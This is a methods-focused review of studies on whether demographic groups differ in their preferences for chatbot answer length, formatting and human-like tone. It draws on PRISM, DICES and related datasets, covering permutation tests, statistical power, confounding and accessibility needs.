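They measure agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its scale is the same as that of Cohen's kappa. For agreement with outsiders they use cross-replication reliability, the measure that Pandita and colleagues applied to offensive speech. The ratio of the two is the group association index:

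$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with everyone else}}.$$

An index near 1 means that group members agree with one another about as much as they agree with everyone else. Among White men in DICES, agreement was 0.218 within the group and 0.173 with everyone else, which gives an index of 1.26. Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with everyone else (0.134), which gives an index of 0.54.

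Some of these ratios would differ from 1 by luck. Standard significance tests assume that every rating is an independent piece of information, but each rating in DICES shares a rater with 349 others and a conversation with 103 others. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test:

1. Compute the index for the real group.
2. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters. Each rater keeps all of their own ratings but receives someone else's age, gender and race.
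3. Compute the index again for the people who now carry the group's label.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value more extreme than the real one.

If random sets of people often produce an index of 1.26 or higher, the real group's value of 1.26 is unremarkable. Shuffling people rather than individual ratings preserves the links among each person's ratings and among the ratings of each conversation, so the test doesn't treat 350 ratings from one person as ratings from 350 people.

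In DICES, some racial and ethnic groups and several combinations of race and gender showed significant results, but age and gender on their own did not. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran 60 tests, applying three measures to each of ten single groups and ten combinations of race and gender. Of these, 17 passed the usual threshold of 0.05. By my count from the definition they give, about six would pass by chance rather than three, because the test checks whichever side of the shuffled distribution the real value falls on.

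The researchers also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It ranks the $m$ results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most $0.05 \times \text{rank}/m$, and accepts that result and all those before it. Only two DICES results in the main analysis passed: the index for White men, and the agreement of Latina women with everyone else. The index for White men is based on nine raters. The shuffling shows that nine randomly chosen raters would seldom give such a high value, but it doesn't test whether the result would hold for a different nine White men.

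The method is also limited for studying style because it measures how much people agree, not what they agree on. A high index could mean that a group consistently prefers short answers or consistently prefers long ones.

### An equation for a difference in taste

A more direct approach is to estimate how strongly a style feature affects each group's choices. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ measure the feature in answers $A$ and $B$. For length, a convenient unit is a doubling of the word count, so $x_A - x_B = 1$ when $A$ is twice as long as $B$. For a rater in group $g$,

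$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = (\beta + \gamma_g)\,(x_A - x_B).$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing $A$, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely to win. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average preference for the feature, and $\gamma_g$, the group-by-style interaction, is how far the group's preference differs from that average. The equation is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that an answer's score depends on the rater's group.

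In an invented example, one answer in every pair is twice as long as the other, $\beta$ is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is +0.1 for one group and −0.1 for another. The log-odds of choosing the longer answer are then 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The logistic function converts these to probabilities of about 65% and 60%, so both groups prefer longer answers, the first slightly more than the second.

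Suppose each member of one group has a 65% chance of choosing the longer answer, and each member of another has a 60% chance. Two members of the first group would make the same choice 54.5% of the time, two members of the second 52%, and one member of each 53%. A test of agreement would almost certainly miss this difference in taste, because raters agree across groups about as often as they do within them.

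Researchers can still use GRASP's shuffling method. They fit the equation to the real data, shuffle the group labels among people, refit it, and see how often the shuffled data give an equally large $\gamma$. This shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, but not whether taste is the cause.

### What else can produce a gap

In another hypothetical case, everyone chooses the list 70% of the time for travel questions and 50% of the time for political ones. Older people ask about travel in 60% of their prompts and younger people in 20%, and the rest of their prompts are political. Older people will then choose lists 62% of the time and younger people 54%, an 8-point gap even though both groups have the same tastes.

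To fix this, the analysis has to let the preference for lists vary by topic. The usual topic term, which raises or lowers all scores for a topic, cancels out because both answers respond to the same prompt. Letting the preference vary quickly divides PRISM's data into small groups. Kirk and colleagues compared men's and women's scores for each model on each topic, and warned that many of these combinations contained only a few people.

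Differences in the quality of answers can also look like differences in taste. The models in PRISM ranged from commercial chatbots to systems with no training for conversation. If the better models also wrote longer answers, and one group cared more about accuracy, that group would choose longer answers more often without liking length any more than other groups do. Kirk and colleagues point out that topic and quality can interact, for example when men ask more about aliens and a particular model answers those questions poorly.

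An equation that allows for both problems might be

$$(\beta + \gamma_g + \delta_t)\,(x_A - x_B) + (\kappa + \lambda_g)\,(q_A - q_B),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the extra taste for the feature on topic $t$, $q$ is the quality of an answer, $\kappa$ is the average weight on quality, and $\lambda_g$ is the group's departure from that average. Leaving out $\lambda_g$ would push some of the difference in concern for quality into $\gamma_g$.

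Measuring $q$ is difficult. A model's average score is not an adequate measure, because raters who like long answers give higher scores to wordy models. In PRISM's later turns, raters see two answers from the same model, which are closer in quality but also closer in style. Rewriting one answer in two styles is the best way to separate style from quality.

Style features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones people like. Kirk and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of 30,049 opening answers, without including demographic groups. With the other features held constant, 100 extra characters were associated with a score 2.7 points higher, a list with a score 7.2 points higher, and line breaks with a score 10.8 points lower.

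The figure for lists is positive on its own, but a list also contains line breaks, so both figures apply. Together they put a list 3.6 points below a single paragraph of the same length, a difference that about 130 extra characters would make up. In an analysis of group differences, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for lists likewise both depend on which other features are in the equation. All the features in this regression together explained less than 6% of the variation in scores.

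Demographic groups overlap. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' breakdown of the DICES raters, 18 of the 25 White raters but only 5 of the 23 Black raters are in the oldest age group. Their age totals differ from those in the original DICES paper, so the exact counts are uncertain. A difference between Black and White raters could therefore partly reflect age. Estimating the effects of age and race together helps separate them, as long as there are enough raters in every combination.

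Four style features and five background variables make 20 possible interactions to test. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 0.05 threshold. Researchers can also measure length in words or characters and divide ages at 30 or at 35, and trying more of these options makes a false positive more likely. They can reduce this risk by naming the main test in advance and reporting the others as exploratory.

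Finally, ratings from one person are not independent. Someone who likes short answers will choose them again and again. If each person judges $m$ pairs and any two of that person's choices have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 350 judgments per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 35.9. DICES's 36,400 ratings would then carry about as much information on a group difference as 1,000 independent ones. One person's judgments never count for more than $1/\rho$ independent comparisons, which is ten here, however many pairs that person judges. A study of groups therefore gains more from recruiting more people than from collecting more judgments from the same people.

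PRISM's ratings come from more people, but one participant still gives up to four scores for each opening prompt. Four scores form six pairs, and treating these as six independent choices would overstate the evidence. However, comparing answers within one person's ratings removes the effect of people who score everything high or everything low.

### How many comparisons it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each group that choose the longer answer, the number of independent comparisons needed per group is about

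$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. In the invented example, the unrounded shares of 64.6% and 59.9% give about 1,700 comparisons per group. In the table, $\beta$ stays at 0.5 and only the size of the group difference changes. The last column assumes that each person judges 20 pairs and that the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1.

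| $\gamma$ for the two groups | Choices for the longer answer | Independent comparisons per group | People per group, 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 63%, 61% | 6,700 | 970 |
| ±0.1 | 65%, 60% | 1,700 | 240 |
| ±0.2 | 67%, 57% | 420 | 60 |
| ±0.3 | 69%, 55% | 180 | 27 |

Halving the difference a study aims to detect roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A modest study can detect a difference of ten points, but detecting a difference of two points takes nearly a thousand people in each group.

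How much the answers differ matters almost as much. If the longer answer in each pair is only 1.4 times as long as the shorter one, $x_A - x_B$ falls to about 0.5. The same groups with the same tastes then choose the longer answer 57% and 55% of the time, and detecting the gap takes about 6,400 comparisons per group. PRISM's word limit makes its answers more similar in length, so using the dataset to study length preferences requires more comparisons.

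### When a study finds no difference

A study that finds no significant difference may have had little chance of finding one. With 300 independent comparisons per group, a study would miss the difference in the invented example almost four times out of five. Even if it estimated a difference of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would include either group choosing longer answers about 8 percentage points more often than the other.

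Small studies also overestimate the differences they detect. With 300 comparisons per group, the observed gap must be nearly 8 points to be significant. The true gap is 4.7 points, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 65%.

The two datasets in GRASP show how much the number of raters affects whether a group difference is significant. Besides DICES, Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media posts. In D3, the roughly 2,000 raters aged 18 to 30 had a group association index of 1.07, which was significant even after correction. In DICES, the 28 millennial raters had almost the same index, 1.05, but it was not significant. DICES's null result for age is therefore weak evidence that age doesn't matter. The D3 result doesn't prove that age matters for judgments of safety, since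 D3 raters judged offensiveness instead.

PRISM has a similar problem with its 106 participants aged 65 or over, who would account for about 560 conversations if they took part at the average rate. Suppose a researcher takes one comparison from each conversation and compares this group with everyone younger. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's choices, the smallest gap the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 7 points. Using all four opening ratings would help somewhat, but the study would probably still miss a gap of 2 or 3 points.

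Averages can hide differences too. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* reports that raters in all demographic groups were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait, but two groups with the same average could still make opposite choices in particular scenarios. In DICES, agreement was unusually high among White men and unusually low among White women, yet the index for White raters as a whole was not significant. Similarly, some older raters might want short answers and others might want every step explained, and their average could match that of younger raters.

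A null result is more informative when its confidence interval is narrow. With 10,000 independent comparisons per group, an estimate of zero in the invented example would have an interval of about ±1.3 points. That would rule out the 5-point gap, at least for the pairs and people in the study.

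## Length, structure and formatting

Raters on average prefer longer answers and, less strongly, answers with lists and headings. It is much less clear whether these preferences vary by demographic group. Most studies that measure them don't compare groups, and the few studies that compare groups measured something related instead, such as a preference for careful reasoning or for articles written by a language model.

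### Length and lists in PRISM

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They measured twelve features of 29,347 opening answers in PRISM, including word count and the number of lines that were list items, headings or bold text. They compared only answers to the same prompt, scored by the same person, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

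Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with scores. With the other features held constant, answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale (95% interval 4.95 to 6.17). Answers that used one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher (1.56 to 2.30).

Participants varied considerably around these averages. Chen and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation between participants was 4.39 points for length and 1.97 points for lists and headings. If these preferences follow a bell curve, about one participant in ten prefers shorter answers, other things being equal, and about one in six prefers fewer lists and headings. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to confirm the variation in length preferences.

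Accounting for people's demographics and experience with AI did not help Chen and colleagues predict which of two answers a person would score higher. Their basic model, which gives each feature the same weight for everyone, was right 65.8% of the time. When they let the weights vary with those characteristics, accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points (0.26 to 0.85).

This is weaker evidence against group differences than it seems. Suppose one group chooses the longer answer 65% of the time and another chooses it 60% of the time. The best guess for both groups is the longer answer, so knowing a person's group wouldn't improve the prediction. Accuracy can even fall, because a model with many extra terms partly fits noise in the data. Chen and colleagues report the change in accuracy but don't estimate how much each group values length, so groups could still differ by a few points.

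Participants' comments were more informative. In them, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the keyword rules used to detect these requests caught only about a fifth of them. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they scored answers in later conversations. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classified what all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how a chatbot should behave, but its categories leave out requests for brevity or a particular language style.

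The preference for length also depends on the conversation. It was 1.68 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics than in those on any subject, and it grew with the length of the prompt. Groups that use chatbots for different things may therefore seem to have different tastes. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a survey in which older regular users were less likely to use chatbots for planning and collaboration (odds ratio 0.82), and people with a degree were more likely to (1.45). Men were less likely than other users to seek personal and emotional support (0.68).

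Current chatbots also write longer answers than those in PRISM, which had a median of 57 words, so the preferences found in PRISM may not apply to them. In an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of ratings in several languages, found that people slightly preferred the longer answer, but less so when it was over 100 words longer. The researchers suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, so it isn't clear that length itself weakened the preference.

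### Three pools of raters

Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, compared the effects of style in three existing collections of preference comparisons: ArenaPref, ChatbotArena and MultiPref. They kept English questions that began with words such as "what" or "how", left out mathematics and code, and selected pairs of answers with similar meanings. This left 1,069 to 1,472 comparisons per collection.

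They used software to score every answer on nine style features. Two of these matter most here:

- Richness is a count of the nouns, adjectives and conjunctions in the answer.
- Presentation records whether the answer contains bold text, italics or lists.

The other seven features are vocabulary complexity, figurative language, friendliness, interactiveness, authoritativeness, persuasiveness and use of the active voice. For each collection, a regression estimated how an increase in a feature changed the odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) that raters preferred an answer.

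Chevi and colleagues found that greater richness raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 88.6% in one pool and 68.3% in another. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, raters would choose the richer one about 65% and 63% of the time, respectively. In a third pool, MultiPref, the estimated increase in odds was only about 20% and not statistically significant. It is unclear which of the first two pools had the stronger preference, because the paper's prose assigns the larger figure to ArenaPref and its results table assigns it to ChatbotArena.

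The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how large an increase they refer to. An increase of one standard deviation, about 35 of the counted words, seems more likely than one extra noun, which can hardly be right because answers contained between 42 and 49 of those words on average. Longer answers contain more nouns and conjunctions, and the regression has no separate term for length, so the richness result may largely be a preference for longer answers.

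Presentation had a significant effect in two of the three pools. More formatting raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 16.0% in one and 23.7% in MultiPref, so it would win about 54% and 55% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. The estimate in the third pool was also positive, at 8.5%, but not significant. Chevi and colleagues don't test whether the pools differ from one another, and raters with the same taste can easily produce a significant result in one pool and a nonsignificant one in another.

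Even a real difference between the pools could not be attributed to demographics, because none of the collections includes the raters' ages, education or other background. The pools may also differ in the questions people asked, the models that answered and the instructions raters received. ArenaPref and ChatbotArena both come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, yet friendliness was significant in only one of them and figurative language only in the other.

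The choice of models alone could produce such differences, since raters who favor a better model will also seem to favor its style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that each model formats its answers in a characteristic way. ChatGPT, for instance, tended to put key points in bold and add headings, while Claude used plainer lists.

### Ten people and their personalities

Chevi and colleagues ran a second study to see whether personality changes the effect of style. They recruited ten daily chatbot users in the United Kingdom, aged 20 to 30, who filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about their trust in language models.

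The participants then adjusted the style of answers to three questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had rewritten the answers at three levels of each of the nine features. Participants moved one slider at a time, keeping the other eight fixed, and chose the version that felt best. The sliders had no labels, so participants couldn't tell that they were choosing, say, a friendlier answer. Repeating this many times should move the settings toward a style the person likes.

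Only 162 of the 600 participants remained after filtering, and each made 60 choices. Chevi and colleagues tested whether each of six traits (five personality traits and trust) changed the effect of each style feature, a total of 54 possible interactions. They describe 17 significant ones, none of which involved formatting. For example, more extraverted participants had a weaker preference for richness.

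The regression has no term for the individual participant, so it treats the 162 choices as if they came from unrelated people, but only ten people supplied the personality scores. If the two most extraverted participants happen to dislike detail, the regression will link extraversion to a dislike of detail. The 17 significant results out of 54 tests are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, even though only about three would be significant by chance.

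The study shows that people can build a preferred style with sliders, and it suggests hypotheses for a larger experiment. It can't establish whether personality affects style preferences, or by how much. It also can't show differences by age or country, because all the participants were young adults in the UK, and it doesn't compare the five women with the five men. Chevi and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to interpret it cautiously.

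### Reasoning, nuance and length

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), another study of PRISM, does compare demographic groups. The researchers scored the answers in 7,960 conversations with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a text has a given quality. The qualities included reasoning, nuance, curiosity, compassion, respect, personal storytelling and toxicity. The researchers combined the reasoning and nuance scores because they rose and fell together.

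Reasoning and nuance predicted high ratings best. A ten-percentage-point rise in the combined measure of the two increased an answer's odds of getting the highest score in its conversation by about 11%. Kyrychenko and colleagues give 18%, because they divided the effect of going from 0% to 100% by ten, which overstates the effect of the first ten points. Answers with personal stories tended to score lower, especially among participants under 45.

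The table shows how much more or less each group's scores rose with reasoning and nuance. Its intervals are calculated from the published standard errors because the paper's own intervals are labeled 95% but are only wide enough for 90%.

| Comparison | Additional change in score for a ten-point rise in reasoning and nuance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White participants against all others | +3.1% | 1.5% to 4.7% |
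| Men against all others | +1.3% | −0.1% to 2.8% |
| Under 45 against older participants | +0.9% | −0.7% to 2.5% |
| People who want AI to reflect their values against those who care less | −2.9% | −4.3% to −1.5% |

The clearest demographic difference is between white participants and everyone else. PRISM's participants come from many countries, and the regression has no term for country, so this difference may partly reflect differences between countries. The estimates for age and gender are small, and their intervals include zero. The analysis doesn't compare levels of education.

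Kyrychenko and colleagues didn't control for length either. Longer answers have more room for reasons and points of view, so they may score higher on reasoning and nuance just because they are longer. Chen and colleagues also found that PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Some of the apparent preference for reasoning could therefore be a preference for length.

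This explanation also fits what the two studies found about people who want AI to reflect their values. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that these people reward reasoning less, and Chen and colleagues found that they reward length less. If the reasoning score partly measures length, both results may reflect the same preference. The difference between white and other participants could likewise be about length, reasoning or both. Adding word count to the regression, and letting its effect vary by group, would help separate the effects of length and reasoning.

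### Articles of similar length

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, compared people's reactions to fact-checking articles by professional fact-checkers with their reactions to ones by GPT-4 and two smaller models. Each of the 99 participants in the United States read five pairs of articles about false COVID-19 claims, without knowing that language models had written half of them. They marked on seven-point scales which article was clearer, which gave all the necessary information and which was more persuasive.

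About 62% of responses favored the model's article on each of the three questions. In written comments, participants praised the model's articles for getting to the point, using everyday words and keeping a calm, neutral tone. Some found the human articles scattered or angry.

The next table gives the odds ratios for preferring the model's article, with 95% intervals. A ratio above 1 means a stronger preference for it.

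| Participant characteristic | Clarity | Necessary information | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1.03 (0.91–1.17) | 1.09 (0.96–1.24) | 1.06 (0.93–1.20) |
| More education | 1.15 (0.94–1.41) | 1.12 (0.91–1.37) | 1.17 (0.95–1.43) |
| Men compared with women | 1.48 (1.05–2.09) | 1.48 (1.05–2.09) | 1.18 (0.84–1.67) |

Men preferred the model's articles for clarity and information more strongly than women did. The estimates for age and education were not significant. For clarity, the ratios were also significant for Black participants, at 2.06 (1.06–4.00), and white participants, at 2.12 (1.13–3.98), and the two groups hardly differed. The comparison group appears to be the seven Asian participants, so both ratios depend heavily on those few people.

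The gender difference is hard to interpret as a difference in taste for style, because the articles differed in organization, tone, vocabulary and evidence all at once, and men may have responded to any of these. The study also can't show who likes longer text, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately matched the articles' lengths. In the full collection, the human articles averaged 765 words and the models' articles 335. For the comparison, the researchers used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, so the averages were 351 and 334. Matching the lengths was sensible for studying the other differences, since the human articles might otherwise have lost simply for being twice as long.

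### Emoji, bold text and expertise

None of these studies estimates how preferences for bold text or emoji differ between groups. Chevi and colleagues count bold text together with italics and lists, while Chen and colleagues combine it with lists and headings. Neither measure includes emoji, and both could hide the preferences of a group that liked bold text but disliked lists.

Assumptions about which answers experts prefer are easier to find than measurements. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset of personal preferences in which the preferred answers for an "AI professor" were noticeably longer than the rejected ones. The researchers suggest this reflects an assumption that professors want as much detail as possible. Itzhak and colleagues assumed nearly the reverse when they invented an experienced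 developer who wants concise answers. Each assumption could be right for some experts or some questions, but neither dataset records real experts' choices.

### When a format is a need

Some readers need answers of a certain length or format because the alternatives are unusable or take far more effort, while others can use either version and find one more pleasant. A preference comparison doesn't distinguish between these readers, since a sighted person who likes brevity and a blind person who can't easily skim both choose the short answer.

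Combining ratings from a small group and a large one can seriously harm the small group. Suppose 2% of raters need short answers and always choose them, while the other 98% choose the long answer 60% of the time. The long answer still gets about 59% of all choices, and a reward model trained on those choices will favor it. The raters who need short answers barely affect the score, although getting the wrong version harms them much more than it would harm the others.

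Blind people often use screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* (2025) explains that a screen reader turns a two-dimensional page into a single list of elements, which the user steps through one at a time. The paper cites studies that found screen-reader users typically take about ten times as long as sighted people to do the same tasks on the web. Screen-reader users can't glance past three unnecessary paragraphs as a sighted person can, so they have to listen to some of each one or find a way to skip it.

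Headings can help screen-reader users navigate if the software marks them as headings. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat interface for blind users that marks the user's messages as one level of heading and the chatbot's replies as another, so that users can jump from message to message. A bold line may look like a heading to a sighted rater, but a screen-reader user can't jump to it as a heading. A sighted rater's preference for headings therefore doesn't show whether those headings would help someone who needs them to navigate.

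Screen-reader users differ in the format they want. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) recommends that coding assistants group related messages and add headings or a table of contents. Many participants in the study, however, liked a view that put everything in one plain-text window, because it was easy to learn and they could read it with the arrow keys. One participant found, though, that this view showed changes to the code but not which files had changed.

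One solution is to let users choose a format instead of relying on raters' average preference. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding tool has a screen-reader mode that turns menus into numbered lists and presents the rest as labeled text in a fixed order. A separate concise style shortens the text but keeps error reports and warnings about destructive actions in full. A general length penalty in a reward model could remove these reports and warnings along with the padding.

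Sighted people may also hear answers, for instance through a smart speaker. At 150 words a minute, a 191-word reply takes about 76 seconds to hear, and an 87-word reply takes 35. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), participants rate answers both as text and as audio, and they must hear each recording to the end before replaying it. The researchers also record age, gender, education and language, so one could test whether a group that likes long answers on a screen still likes them when listening. But the background questionnaire doesn't ask about eyesight or reading difficulties, so the researchers can't identify people who need audio.

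Raters' preferences are also a poor guide to what people with low literacy can use. People who struggle with written English are unlikely to spend much time comparing written answers in English, and PRISM required fluency. In two of the pools that Chevi and colleagues studied, harder vocabulary raised the odds of preference by 26.9% and 45.9%. Education is only a rough substitute for a reading test, since people with the same degree can read at very different levels, especially in a second language.

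Ratings of clarity don't establish how well readers understood a text. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the language models' articles were harder to read than the human ones by standard readability formulas, yet participants called them clearer in most responses. The formulas are based on features such as word and sentence length, so they may miss good organization. But participants may also have felt that they understood more than they did, and the study didn't test what they learned.

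Researchers could distinguish a need for short answers from a preference for them by giving people short and long versions of comparable answers, timing their reading, and asking questions about the content. Someone who understands both versions equally well and picks the short one prefers brevity. If they can answer the questions only after reading the short version, they need it, whichever version they say they like.

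## Tone and human-like language

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) illustrates human-like tone with two possible chatbot answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. One is "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." The other is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe," which sounds more like a person but gives the same fact with less certainty.

The results of three studies on who prefers which kind of answer seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to choose the less human-like answer, and detected no differences between demographic groups. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified people's free-text wishes and found that more people asked for a chatbot that acts human than for one that doesn't. Men and people with graduate degrees asked for politeness less often than others. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) reports "significant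 demographic divides" over which chatbots' advice people prefer.

### He said, she said, it said

Cheng and colleagues' measure, HumT, compares how likely a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said". "Hello!" is much likelier after "she said", and a block of computer code is likelier after "it said". For a text $s$, the score is

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}.$$

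The probabilities come from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A score of 0 means the human and nonhuman versions are equally likely, and a score of 0.08 means the human version is $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.08, times as likely. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters (roughly 50 words), which covers most of a typical PRISM answer but only the opening of a long one.

To check the measure, four students who knew the project judged whether 120 texts seemed to come from a human-like source. They agreed fairly well (a kappa above 0.6), and the measure's scores were higher for the texts that most of them called human-like.

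Texts with high HumT scores contain many pronouns, especially "I", so a chatbot can get a high score by using the first person to decline a question. One PRISM participant asked whether trans women should compete in women's sports. Claude 2.1 began by saying that it had no definitive view, while another model began by describing the debate. Claude's answer had the higher HumT score, but the participant preferred the other model's answer. This participant may not have objected to a human tone and may simply have wanted an answer.

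A chatbot can also score high on HumT without sounding especially warm. Cheng and colleagues built a similar score for warmth, which compares speakers such as "the friend" and "the mentor" with speakers such as "the stranger" and "the dictator". In chatbot answers, its correlation with HumT was 0.45. HumT correlated much more strongly, at 0.87, with a score for social closeness, which compares phrases such as "my friend said" with "the stranger said".

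### Which answers people chose

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts in five collections of preference data, including PRISM. In all five, the preferred answers had lower average scores for human-like language. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the average was 0.04 for preferred answers and 0.08 for rejected ones. The paper's text gives 0.08 for the preferred answers, but this must be a slip, because the chart and the conclusion both show them scoring lower. The averages convert to ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08, which is why the researchers describe the preferred answers as 4% less human-like.

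The 4% is a difference in the wording of the answers, and it doesn't directly show how often people chose the less human-like one. It could come from a slight preference in most conversations or a strong preference in a few.

Tone may not be the whole cause, either. Some of the models in PRISM were poor, and their failures could look human. When a participant asked about the legalization of weed, one model replied that it was "feeling nostalgic" and asked whether the user remembered that marijuana had been illegal. Anyone might reject that answer as useless. Length could matter too, because PRISM participants generally liked longer answers, and Cheng and colleagues found that longer texts tended to score as less human-like in at least one of the two kinds they examined, chatbot answers and web pages. The comparison of averages doesn't adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer.

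An experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating tone. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like answer. Then 492 people in the United States compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, with three judgments per prompt. The retrained model won on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On prompts from PRISM, the figures were 44% and 35%.

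The participants disagreed sharply in their comments. One chose the original model's answer as "more human and friendly which I prefer". Another disliked a chatbot implying that it was sorry, since chatbots don't feel things. Others chose the retrained model's answers because they were less wordy or gave more detail, so even this experiment didn't vary tone alone.

People can also find an answer too impersonal. When Cheng and colleagues simply instructed a model to sound less human, participants disliked the results, which often seemed mechanical and awkward. So although people on average prefer lower HumT scores among existing chatbots, they don't necessarily want the lowest score possible. Many may want a tone between mechanical and chatty, and existing chatbots may on average be slightly too chatty.

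### The missing group estimates

Cheng and colleagues wondered whether women, for example, might prefer warmer language. They found no statistically significant differences in PRISM by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives group averages, confidence intervals, the number of people compared or the test used. The power calculation in the appendix is for how many texts the students needed to label to validate the measure.

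Without confidence intervals, the result doesn't rule out modest differences between groups. A comparison between two equal halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of the overall average. For example, if the data placed the overall gap between 3% and 5%, and the true gap were 5% for men and 3% for women, a test would miss the difference about half the time. It is also unclear whether the researchers compared each group's gap between preferred and rejected answers, or only the scores of the answers each group preferred. The second method could confuse differences in taste with differences in topic, since groups in PRISM asked about different things.

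### What people asked for

PRISM's opening survey asked participants to imagine instructing an AI on how to behave "no matter what task you ask it to perform", and to describe in two to five sentences which "characteristics, personality traits or features" it should consistently show. Their answers averaged 40 words. Mentioning personality traits may have prompted some people to think about friendliness or manners.

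Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified these answers using a list of values from earlier research and added codes such as human simulation. For each value, the coder marked whether the participant wanted it, rejected it, had mixed feelings about it or didn't mention it.

Politeness was a common request, made by 22% of participants. This code covers respect and kindness, as well as requests to avoid slang or harsh language. Requests for a friendly, patient or supportive chatbot fell under a separate code for helpfulness, friendship and love, which applied to 23% of participants.

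Participants were more divided over whether an AI should simulate a human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. Some who wanted it asked only for natural conversation or for a chatbot that didn't sound like a robot. One knew that an AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Among those who rejected it, some wanted the AI to "maintain a distance", and a few worried that it might replace human relationships.

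The codes exclude specific requests about brevity or language style, but a code for being easy to understand includes some requests for concise answers.

In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's regressions, men were 5.6 percentage points less likely to ask for politeness than otherwise similar participants ($\beta = -0.056$, p = 0.019). With an overall rate of 22% and about as many men as women, that corresponds to roughly 19% of men and 25% of women. People with a graduate or professional degree were 11.2 points less likely to ask for it ($\beta = -0.112$, p < 0.001).

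The appendix gives somewhat different figures, with a gap of 6 points for men (95% interval 1 to 11) and 9 points for graduates (interval 3 to 16). The direction is the same in both versions, but the size of the education gap is less certain than the three decimal places suggest.

Gender made a larger difference to requests for friendliness and support. Men were 12.5 points less likely to make them (p < 0.001), and people with graduate degrees were 8.8 points less likely (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that men and highly educated people may see AI more as a tool for getting things done. This is consistent with the results, but the survey didn't ask people for their reasons.

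Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these regressions exploratory. They first used LASSO, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, to merge categories that seemed to make no difference, and then fitted ordinary regressions to the same data. Because the data had already helped to choose which categories to keep, the p-values from the second step look stronger than they should.

They also did this for about 13 values, with region and several other characteristics in the equations. A strict correction for 13 tests of gender would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The gender difference in friendliness would pass, but the one in politeness would not. The education difference in politeness would pass with the p-value in the main text but fail with the 0.006 in the appendix.

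### When coders disagree

A second person independently coded 10% of the answers, and the two coders' average agreement was $\kappa = 0.49$, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They often disagreed about what belonged under friendship and love, so the largest gender difference involves one of the codes they agreed on least. The average doesn't show how well they agreed on politeness.

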